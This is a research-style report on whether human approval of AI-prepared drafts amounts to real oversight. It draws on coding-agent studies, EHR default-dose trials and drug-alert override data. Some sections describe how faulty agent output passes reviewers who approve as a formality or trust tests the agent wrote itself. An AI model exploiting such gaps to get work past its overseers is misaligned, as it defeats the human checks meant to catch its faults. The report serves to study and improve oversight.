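# How much real oversight occurs when people approve AI-prepared drafts

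## What a reviewer does, and how to measure whether it matters

Many AI systems prepare work that takes effect only after a person accepts it. In a hospital, software fills in a prescription and a doctor signs it, or a language model writes an answer to a patient's question and a nurse sends it. In a software company, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs over many steps with little help) proposes a command, and a developer presses a key to allow it. Here, a draft is anything a system prepares for a person to approve, whether an order, a message, a note, a plan or a command. An approval gate is a point where a person must accept a draft before it takes effect.

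Organisations put people at approval gates to stop the mistakes that AI systems make. Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent. We therefore need to measure how often reviewers change anything for the better, and the records from most approval gates are a poor guide to this.

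### One draft, from preparation to approval

A developer might ask a coding agent for a routine that deletes customer records seven years after an account closes. If the agent misreads the request and counts the seven years from the day the account opened, the routine will run without errors but delete records that the company still has to keep.

The developer's influence starts before this draft exists. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some wrote standing instructions for their agents and lists of things the agents must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent or cut the task into small pieces they could test one by one. In the example, one sentence about closing dates in the instructions would have prevented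 the fault. This work reduces the number of faulty drafts that reach the gate, but approval logs don't record the developer's contribution.

Reading comes next, and it changes only what the reviewer knows. The developers in these interviews varied widely in how closely they read. One, whose code had to fit into a larger system, said "I read every single line", another looked only at the agent's plan and the end result, and several skimmed. A reviewer who skims the deletion routine may miss the line with the wrong date.

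Even a reviewer who sees the line may let it pass, because it is good code. Finding the fault requires checking the draft against something outside it, such as the original request or the rule on how long to keep records. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. That works only as far as the tests are good, and tests the agent wrote from the same misreading will pass. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the defects. Here, a generic check would be to run the routine and see that it finishes, while a check that could expose the fault would be to run it on an account that opened ten years ago and closed last month.

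Once the developer finds the fault, they can fix the line by hand or send the draft back to the agent. The interviewed developers complained that after sending a draft back they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other places too. The developer may also edit the draft without fixing the fault, for example by renaming a variable and tidying a comment but leaving the date as it was.

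At the approval step, the developer can accept, refuse, or ask a colleague. Accepting takes the same keypress whether the developer tested the old account or only glanced at the plan. Little new information arrives at this stage, so the decision can be only as good as the reading and checking before it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four general requirements for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough understanding of the system and the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An approval gate gives reviewers causal power by design, but it doesn't by itself give them epistemic access. A reviewer who has no time to open the file, for example, can reject a draft without understanding it.

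### Oversight as a difference

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when risks require it, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That standard implies comparing the real-world outcomes of the same stream of drafts with and without the reviewer. In this report, oversight means the difference the reviewer makes to those outcomes.

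The difference can be zero even when the reviewer works hard, for example if every draft was already sound. It can also be negative, since reviewers sometimes spoil good drafts. When it is close to zero because people approve as a formality, it is misleading to describe the system as having human review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that AI agents in finance have, in effect, more autonomy than they are configured to have if the approvals are pro forma.

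Nobody can run the same week twice, with and without the reviewer, so researchers and companies rely on measures that approximate the difference.

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Approval rate | drafts the reviewer accepts as they stand ÷ all drafts |
| Edit rate, by draft | drafts the reviewer changes before approval ÷ all drafts |
| Edit rate, by word | words the reviewer changes ÷ all words in the draft |
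| Catch rate (*c*) | faulty drafts the reviewer corrects or rejects ÷ all faulty drafts |
| False rejection rate (*f*) | sound drafts the reviewer rejects or needlessly changes ÷ all sound drafts |
| Relative AI reliance | cases where the person gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right |
| Relative self-reliance | cases where the person keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong |

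### Why the approval rate says so little

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect, because the software logs every click. It mixes two quite different things. If a share *p* of drafts is faulty, the reviewer stops *pc* of all drafts rightly and (1 − *p*)*f* wrongly, so that

approval rate = 1 − [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

(The formula counts a draft as approved only if it goes through unchanged. Many logs also count drafts that the reviewer edited first, which pushes the figure up.)

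Suppose 1% of drafts are faulty. Reviewer A catches 14% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 2.9% of the sound ones. Reviewer B catches every faulty draft and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones.

| Per 10,000 drafts | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty drafts stopped | 14 | 100 |
| Faulty drafts let through | 86 | 0 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 287 | 198 |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |

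An auditor with only the approval log could not tell reviewer A from reviewer B, or either of them from someone who rejects 3% of drafts at random. That person would also approve 97% of drafts and would stop three of the hundred faulty ones. Reviewer B and the values of *p* and *f* are invented, but reviewer A resembles real people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for the company's coding agent and, in a separate experiment, a catch rate of about 14%.

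Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the same problem for yes-or-no decisions. In their example, an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven and overrides three. If the person overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If the person overrides three right ones instead, only four are. An acceptance rate of 70% is thus compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%. A person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and follows 70% of each, can expect to get 58% of decisions right, which is worse than the 70% from accepting everything.

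The approval rate is even less informative when faults are rare. If 1% of drafts are faulty and the reviewer approves 97%, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%, because the 300 rejections per 10,000 drafts could include all 100 faulty ones or none. The approval rate proves that faulty drafts got through only if it exceeds the share of sound drafts. At the same fault rate, a reviewer who approves 99.5% must have let through at least half of the faulty drafts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues the extreme case, that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. Such an operator might be reviewing and missing every error, but the outcome would be the same.

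*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists review time among the evidence to collect. This evidence is similarly one-sided, because it can show that a reviewer didn't read a draft but can't confirm that they did. A reviewer who spends two seconds on a 400-line draft can't have read it, while one who takes ten minutes may have studied it carefully or taken a break.

### What edits, catches and false rejections leave out

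Edit rates can misrepresent oversight in two ways, although an edit at least shows that the reviewer touched the text. A reviewer can read a draft carefully, find nothing wrong and leave it unchanged, which the edit rate cannot distinguish from inattention. The worse problem is that an edited draft can still contain a serious error. For example, a nurse might soften the greeting in a reply to a patient but miss a wrong dose, which then goes out to the patient. Counting the words changed does not help, because the greeting may have more words than the dose. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises organisations to combine correction rates with reviews of individual cases, since a high correction rate need not mean good oversight.

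The catch rate comes much closer to what one wants to know. It has a cheap trick built into it, though: a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, observes that a test which scores only hits "rewards suspicion". Its remedy comes from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise. The theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity,

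*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who rejects faulty and sound drafts equally often scores zero, however many they reject. Reviewer A scores about 0.8 and reviewer B about 4.6 (after a small standard correction, because a catch rate of exactly 100% would make the formula infinite). A companion measure, the criterion, describes how readily the reviewer rejects anything at all. Two reviewers may have the same sensitivity and differ only in how suspicious they are.

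False rejections also matter because sound drafts usually far outnumber faulty ones, so even a small *f* produces many of them. Let *L* be the harm from a fault that slips through and *K* the harm from a needless rejection. Before subtracting the reviewer's time, the gate is worth *pcL* − (1 − *p*)*fK* per draft. For reviewer B this is positive once *L* is about twice *K*, while for reviewer A *L* must be more than twenty times *K*. Even reviewer A is worth having if the fault is a command that wipes a database and a rejection causes a minute's delay, but probably not if the fault is a clumsy phrase in a letter.

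Neither rate measures how serious the faults were. A reviewer who catches nine spelling mistakes and misses one lethal dose has a catch rate of 90%. Calculating either rate also requires knowing which drafts were faulty. This is fairly easy to determine for a command that deletes the wrong folder, but two competent doctors may disagree about whether an omission from a clinical note is a fault. The catch rate then depends on whose judgment the researcher adopts.

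### The two reliance scores

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance take into account the reviewer's own opinion before seeing the AI's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced these scores in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) because acceptance alone cannot show whether a person told good advice from bad. Someone who accepts a right answer may have recognised it as right, or may already have thought the same. In this method, the person answers first, then sees the AI's advice, and can then revise the answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whom the person relied on, and calculate both scores from the other four. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the ideal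 is 1 on both.

In their experiment 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation kept their right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time but took up right advice only 30% of the time. Their accuracy barely moved, from 55.5% to 53.9%. From the accuracy alone one would conclude that the advice had no effect, whereas the scores reveal people who mostly stuck to their first answer, for better and worse. (The researchers had chosen the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, so the accuracy figures do not carry over to ordinary use.)

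Both scores leave out cases where the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. That is a serious gap when judging an approval gate, because a shared misconception is among the most likely reasons for a faulty draft to get through. Most of the evidence also comes from people with no stake in the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay participants.

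### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers calculate the reliance scores by comparing a person's judgments before and after seeing the draft. In ordinary approval, reviewers don't record a first judgment. A doctor, for example, sees the prescription already filled in. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Both reliance scores were about 64%.

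That is a clear gain over physicians working alone. To measure oversight, though, the physicians' final answers must be compared with those of the model working alone, and by that comparison they did worse. The published counts imply that the model was right in about 87.5% of the same decisions, so accepting every one of its answers unread would have beaten the physicians' final answers by roughly five percentage points. Because the same data can show both that AI helped people and that their review failed to improve on its answers, readers need to check which baseline a study uses before drawing conclusions from it.

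Before-and-after studies also have weaknesses. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of thinking about a question twice. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to a first answer because they gave it. Asking reviewers for a first answer may therefore make them more independent than they normally are at the gate.

Planting errors measures the catch rate directly. The tester inserts a draft with a known fault, blocks it from taking effect, and records whether the reviewer stops it. The tester knows which drafts are faulty and doesn't have to wait for faults to occur naturally. At a natural fault rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to go through 10,000 drafts to meet 100 faults. Small tests still leave wide margins of error. A reviewer who catches ten planted errors out of ten may have a true catch rate as low as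 about 74%, at 95% confidence. The test may also overstate the catch rate if the planted faults are cruder, and so easier to see, than those a good model makes, or if reviewers expect a test and look harder than usual. To measure false rejections too, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors.

The remaining method changes the draft at random and needs neither a first answer nor a known fault. Suppose a hospital's software fills in 10 tablets for a randomly chosen half of its patients and 20 for the other half. Both halves need the same amount on average, so if doctors decided for themselves, the signed prescriptions would have the same average in both. If they average 11 and 19 tablets instead, eight tablets of the original ten-tablet difference remained after the doctors' review, and the draft determined most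 of the outcome.

If nobody recorded people's first answers, a comparison group that sees no draft can help estimate how often people accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method. If 40% of people disagree with the AI's answer without seeing it, but only 10% disagree after seeing it, then an estimated three quarters of those who would have disagreed (30 of every 40) accepted the advice. This estimate describes the group and cannot identify who changed their mind.

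Randomly changing the draft shows how much it affects doctors' decisions, but not whether they were wrong to follow it, since 10 tablets and 20 may both be defensible. A hospital also cannot randomly give real patients a dose it knows to be harmful. It can only vary between drafts it would be content to see signed, so these experiments are most informative about choices where more than one option is medically acceptable.

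## Pre-filled orders: how far the default decides the prescription

Prescribing software is a simple case of an approval gate because the draft is often a single number. A doctor types the name of a drug into the electronic health record, the software in which hospital staff keep charts and write orders. A form opens with some fields already filled in, such as a quantity of 20 tablets, which someone at the hospital chose when setting up the form. The doctor can change the number without giving a reason, but if they sign the form as it stands, the patient gets 20 tablets. The 20 is a default, a value or choice that is already filled in and stands unless the person changes it.

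Order sets can also have defaults. An order set is a list of orders that often go together, such as the tests and medicines for a patient admitted with asthma. If the hospital ticks an order in advance, it goes through unless the doctor unticks it. In most of the studies below, the software doesn't assess the patient, so it shows the same 20 tablets for a sprain and a broken leg.

Researchers offer three explanations for why people leave defaults alone. The first is effort. Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, studied a form on which ordering the recommended quantity took 9 keystrokes and a larger one took 24. The second is that the number looks like advice, since people assume that whoever set up the form had a reason for choosing it. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default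 Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, quote a trainee surgeon: "We’re very hardwired to believe Epic" (Epic is the record system). The third is anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number seen first. A doctor who changes a default of 20 might enter 15, when they would have entered 10 in an empty field.

If doctors accept the default to save effort or because they read it as advice, the extra prescriptions should match the default exactly. Anchoring should also pull the prescriptions that doctors change toward the default. None of the studies described here cleanly separates the three explanations, though some of their results are relevant.

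### Changing the number at random

Most of the studies concern opioid painkillers such as oxycodone, because American hospitals want to send patients home with fewer leftover tablets. Montoy and colleagues (2020) best isolated the effect of the default quantity. For 20 weeks in two emergency departments, in San Francisco and Oakland, they changed the default for three opioid products every four weeks, choosing at random among 5, 10 and 15 tablets and an empty field. According to the trial's registration, UCSF's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*, prescribers had to enter a quantity when the field was empty. Nobody told the clinicians about the changes or the study. The researchers also included prescriptions from the eight weeks before and the eight weeks after, when the default was 20 tablets at one hospital and 12 at the other. In all, 104 clinicians wrote 4,320 prescriptions.

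Clinicians prescribed 0.19 more opioid tablets for each extra tablet in the default, according to Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020). They prescribed an average of 2.9 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of 20. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.12) after adjusting for other factors. This is good evidence that the default affects prescribing, but the effect may be small.

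The researchers also compared the settings in 15 pairs. In eight, clinicians prescribed fewer tablets with the lower default, and in six the researchers found no difference. In the remaining pair, clinicians prescribed 1.4 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12. This may be because only one hospital used 12, and only outside the randomised weeks, so the comparison is partly between hospitals. Every comparison with 20 is also partly between hospitals. Within the randomised weeks, a default of 5 led to 1.8 fewer tablets than a default of either 10 or 15.

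### How much of a change reaches the patient

A simple ratio puts studies like this on one scale:

pass-through = change in the quantity prescribed ÷ change in the default.

Pass-through is the share of a change in the default that reaches the patient, so it is 0% when clinicians write what they would have written anyway. Montoy and colleagues' estimates correspond to a pass-through of 19%, or 8% after adjustment.

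Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied patients going home after surgery in the Yale New Haven health system, which had cut its default from 30 pills to 12. The median prescription fell by 10 pills, about 56% of the 18-pill cut in the default. That pass-through is roughly three times the higher figure from the emergency departments. Surgeons may rely on defaults more than emergency doctors do, but much of the gap probably comes from using the median.

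Medians can mislead here because prescriptions cluster at round numbers. Suppose 51 of 100 prescriptions are for 30 pills and 49 are for 20, so the median is 30. If two prescriptions change from 30 pills to 20, the median drops by 10 pills but the average drops by only 0.2. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a Memphis emergency department, where the median fell by eight tablets after a change to the form and the average fell by only 2.8. For the Yale study, *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* (George, 2020) reports a fall of more than 15% in the amount of opioids prescribed. If the average had been about 30 pills, 15% would be four or five pills, and the pass-through would be about a quarter.

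A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, and opioid prescribing was already falling across the United States. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues therefore randomised 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York (*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, 2021). Half got a default of 10 tablets, and the rest kept their old forms, which typically showed 30 or nothing. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites with the new default and from 28.4% to 36.0% at the others. After adjustment, the researchers attributed 7.6 percentage points to the default, about half the 15.8 points that a before-and-after study would have reported.

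They also estimated that the new default reduced the average prescription by 2.1 tablets, roughly 10% of the cut in the default if the old default was 30. This estimate is less reliable because some very large prescriptions make the averages unstable, and because the average fell further, before adjustment, at the sites that kept their old forms.

*Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues) reports averages from a hospital that cut its default from 20 tablets to 12, but the study had no comparison group.

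| Study | Change in default | Change in quantity prescribed | Pass-through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montoy and colleagues | per tablet, random | 0.19 tablets on average (0.08 adjusted) | 19% (8%) |
| Bachhuber and colleagues | typically 30 to 10 | 2.1 fewer on average | about 10% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 20 to 12 | 2.0 fewer on average | 25% |
| Chiu and colleagues | 30 to 12 | 10 fewer at the median | 56% |

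These figures don't show how the effect is distributed among patients. A pass-through of 19% could mean that the default moved every prescription about a fifth of the way toward it, or that one doctor in five signed whatever the form showed while the others ignored it. If the default were 10 tablets too high, every patient would get about two extra tablets in the first case. In the second, most patients would get the right amount and the rest would get 10 extra.

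There is some evidence that many doctors sign the default unchanged. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, followed two emergency departments that replaced an empty field with a default of 10 tablets. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, while prescriptions for 11 to 19 and for 20 became less common. But Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023) note in their review, *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, that the average quantity did not change detectably. The apparent strength of a default therefore depends on whether it is measured by the share of prescriptions that match it or by the number of tablets prescribed.

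The effect on exact matches was larger still among patients aged 12 to 25 who had their tonsils out at a Michigan hospital. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, lowered the default from 30 doses to 12. Compared with patients on another surgical service, the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by about 45 percentage points, and the number of doses fell by 29%. On these figures, the default determined the quantity for nearly half the patients, though the trial covered only 237 and did not assign them at random.

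### When the field is empty

An empty field shows what clinicians prescribe without a default. Wang and Groene, in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (2020), call this active choice, because the prescriber has to decide before going on. In Montoy and colleagues' study, clinicians with an empty field prescribed two fewer tablets than those with a default of 20. The default of 20 thus seems to have added tablets that clinicians would not have chosen on their own.

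The Memphis hospital did the reverse and removed a default of 20 tablets. Lord and colleagues found that the average prescription then fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4. Quantities also varied more, which may mean that prescribers had begun to decide case by case, or may only mean that doctors differ in their habits. Senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, while surgical trainees, who wrote many of the prescriptions, hardly changed theirs. The trainees may have come to see 20 as the normal amount, in which case a default can keep influencing prescriptions after it is removed. This study also had no comparison group, and national attention to opioids was growing during the four months after the change.

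Removing a default doesn't always reduce the quantity prescribed. Lord and colleagues cite *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018), in which quantities also fell when a hospital removed a default of 20, and two other studies in which removal made little difference. Lord and colleagues think the old default in those two studies, 15 tablets, was already close to what doctors would have written.

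Ancker and colleagues also found that the effect depended on existing habits when two New York organisations introduced a default of 12 pills, three days' supply. At an academic practice, the share of prescriptions for 12 pills or fewer rose from about 12% to 31%, with an estimated immediate increase of 11 percentage points after adjusting for the existing trend. At a network of community clinics, where 44% of prescriptions were already that small, the rise was 7 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

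The researchers suggest a ceiling effect at the clinics, but more than half of the prescriptions there were still larger than recommended, so they could have fallen further. The difference between the old forms may matter as much. The clinics' forms had empty fields, while some forms at the academic practice had defaults of 7 or 30 days' supply, so the change there also removed a high default.

The clinics also offer a rough test of the effort explanation. The new form cut the work of ordering 12 pills from 24 keystrokes to 9, yet staff placed 147 of these orders in the six months after the change, compared with 148 in the six months before. Total prescribing was falling, which makes the comparison less reliable, but saving keystrokes clearly didn't cause a large increase in these orders.

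### Orders ticked in advance

A box is either ticked or not, so the default's effect is easier to see. Raban and colleagues reviewed nine changes to hospital defaults, and all nine moved orders in the direction the hospital wanted. The differences are large, although most of the studies compared one period with another and the reviewers rated none of them as having a low risk of bias.

| Order | Placed when ticked in advance | Placed when not ticked | Difference |
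| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous heart monitoring | 79.1% | 21.3% | 58 points |
| Platelet count after a platelet transfusion | 59.4% | 7.0% | 52 points |
| Lung function test in asthma | 55.9% | 18.8% | 37 points |
| Antiseptic mouthwash in intensive care | 90.4% | 55.3% | 35 points |
| Weighing the patient on admission for asthma | 94.8% | 79.2% | 16 points |

If the patients in the two periods were alike, the difference in order rates is the share of cases in which the tick determined whether the order was placed. For the platelet count, doctors ordered the test about 7% of the time whatever the form showed, and about 41% of the time they went without it even when the hospital had ticked it. In the remaining 52% they did whatever the form had set. When the researchers unticked the box again, orders fell back to 7.5%, so a coincidental change in practice is an unlikely explanation.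 The tick made less difference to weighing asthma patients because almost everyone already did it.

Leaving an option off a form can matter as much as pre-selecting it. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, describe an English hospital that removed starch solution from a template for intravenous fluids. Doctors could still order it elsewhere in the system, but average use fell from 480 ml to 21 ml per patient. That study had no comparison group. *The effect of a test ordering software intervention* reports a randomised trial in which family doctors received new software with some tests removed from a shortcut menu. Their orders for those tests fell from 31.3 to 13.9 per 100 consultations, compared with a fall from 33.8 to 30.8 among doctors who kept the old software. The new software also displayed guideline ratings beside some tests,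 so the menu change may not explain the whole difference.

A more recent trial comes closer to AI-prepared drafts because an algorithm chose the patients. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) used it to select 562 people with advanced cancer from their health records. In the randomly chosen intervention group, a referral to palliative care went ahead by default unless the clinician opted out and gave a reason. In that group, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. Ordinary defaults don't require a reason for opting out, so the trial cannot show the effect of the pre-filled order alone. Even with this requirement, more than half of the patients in the intervention group had no consultation.

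### Is keeping the default a decision?

A doctor can have good reasons for leaving a default alone. If 10 or 15 tablets would both do, it makes sense to accept the number on the form, and if colleagues chose that number carefully, deferring to them may be better than guessing. The Michigan hospital had based its default of 12 doses on what earlier patients reported taking, and lowering the default did not change patients' pain control, so the doctors who signed for 12 seem to have prescribed a sensible amount.

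Interviews with surgeons suggest that not all of them were weighing the number of doses. Chua and colleagues interviewed 16 surgeons from the same hospital, and none had noticed that the default had changed from 30 doses to 12, although ten had signed at least one prescription for 12. Several of those ten wrongly believed that the new default had not affected them. One senior surgeon said, "It obviously did change the way I prescribe, but not - not with my knowledge." A surgeon who signed for 30 doses one year and 12 the next, for similar patients, could have considered the number each time without noticing the change, but would have had to find both numbers reasonable.

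White, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing*, found the same gap between what prescribers said and what they did when two health systems introduced a default of 15 pills. They interviewed only six prescribers, most of whom were unaware of the change and said they decided based on the patient's condition. Yet at one system, prescriptions for exactly 15 pills rose from 15.9% to 37.2% of the total. The rise at the other was small and could have been chance. The prescribers interviewed may not have been the ones whose prescribing changed.

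Deference to expertise cannot justify what happened in Montoy and colleagues' study either, because the researchers chose the numbers at random. The clinicians might have mistaken the numbers for advice.

Defaults seem to work even when clinicians are told about them. The hospital that Johnson and colleagues studied announced its new default in emails and staff meetings, and prescriptions still fell. Some clinicians may have agreed with the reasons given and would have cut back anyway, so for them keeping the default would have been a considered choice. The study cannot separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the number on the form.

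When the same clinicians prescribe differently because only the pre-filled number has changed, some of their signatures cannot reflect an independent view of the quantity. Montoy and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum share of prescriptions affected. The average prescription changed by 2.9 tablets between defaults of 5 and 20. If no prescription changed by more than the 15 tablets between the two defaults, at least 19% must have changed, or about 8% using the adjusted estimate. For those patients, whoever configured the form influenced the quantity without ever seeing them. Raban and colleagues warn that defaults put the burden of deciding what care is appropriate on the system's designer.

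The same figures also show that clinicians used their judgment. At Johnson and colleagues' hospital, the average prescription was 14 tablets while the form still showed 20, which means many prescribers must have lowered the number. Doctors also regularly overrode the form in the hospital studies of pre-ticked orders.

The pass-through does not measure how often doctors catch wrong doses, since nearly all of these experiments changed the default from one value a doctor could defend to another. A plainly absurd default may stand out. One of the trainee surgeons recalled forms that offered far more doses than anyone would give, and others that offered a single dose. Less obvious mistakes can get through. In *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, an interview study, hospital pharmacists and physicians described prescribing errors that arose when someone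 accepted an incorrect default order.

In the trial by Bachhuber and colleagues, patients did not need more repeat prescriptions overall after the default fell to 10 tablets. Among those on the most tightly controlled opioids, however, repeat prescriptions rose by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 points, relative to patients on other opioids. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that 10 tablets were too few for some of these patients and that their doctors had not raised the number.

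## Safety alerts: what high override rates do and do not show

Prescribing software also checks doctors' orders. For example, the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim slows the body's removal of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and so raises the risk of bleeding. If a doctor prescribes the antibiotic to a patient who takes warfarin, the software finds the pair in a stored list of drug interactions and opens a window over the order form. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, such a window explains the interaction and its possible harms, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. Other rules check the order against the patient's age, allergies, kidney function and existing prescriptions.

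The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning by going ahead anyway. Some systems ask for a reason, usually chosen from a menu. Others only add a line of warning text to the form, and the doctor overrides it by carrying on.

Safety alerts reverse the roles at an approval gate, because the doctor writes the draft and the software flags a possible problem. A doctor who overrides an alert keeps their own decision, while a reviewer who rejects an AI-prepared draft gives up work the AI has already done. The doctor has also thought about the patient before the alert appears, which a reviewer may not have done. High override rates therefore don't show that doctors would be equally ready to reject a faulty draft.

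Reviewing an alert and reviewing a draft are still similar in that one click lets the work continue, most of those clicks do no harm, and the log doesn't record what the person read or knew. Alerts should be easier to review in one respect, because the window shows the suspected fault, while someone reviewing a draft has to find it.

### What the click records

The reason a doctor gives for overriding an alert often adds little. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that doctors often promise a later action, such as lowering the dose or ordering a test, which they must then remember to take. Some reasons leave the matter to a colleague, who often can't see them, and some have nothing to do with drug interactions. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain,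 Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) cites a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had said they would monitor the patient.

Counting clicks can also understate how often doctors follow alerts, because a doctor may dismiss an alert and lower the dose a minute later. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that measured acceptance both by clicks and by searching patients' charts for later corrections. Searching the charts raised the measured acceptance rate from 18% to 47%, from 26% to 41% and from 40% to 66%. Some of those doctors might have made the correction without any alert, so the higher figures may overstate the alerts' effect.

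The log can also err in the other direction, by undercounting overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. According to the log, doctors changed the order in 182 cases. The published counts imply that in 155 of the 182, a doctor issued the same prescription to the same patient again within 48 hours. The override rate in the sample was 52% by the log and 93% by the charts.

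### How often overrides are appropriate

Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The software raised 157,483 alerts on about 2 million medication orders, and clinicians overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. The researchers then reviewed the charts behind 600 overrides and judged an average of 53% appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, list the results by type of alert:

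| What the alert concerned | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A preferred substitute for the drug | 85% | 57% |
| The patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| The patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| An allergy | 77% | 92% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| A duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts at almost the same rate. Most of the allergy overrides were justified, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, but most of the kidney overrides were not. A hospital that looked only at override rates would conclude that it had the same problem with both types of alert.

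Other studies vary even more. In the 23 that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode them. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), but rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Rates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Given this variation, the pooled override rate is little help in predicting the rate at any one hospital, and it doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes.

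Some of the spread comes from the judges, who tend to agree within a study because they settle their criteria beforehand, but can differ a great deal across studies. Nanji also worked on *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), which covered the same three years and found nearly the same override rate for kidney alerts. But its judges rated 29.4% of the sampled overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the earlier table.

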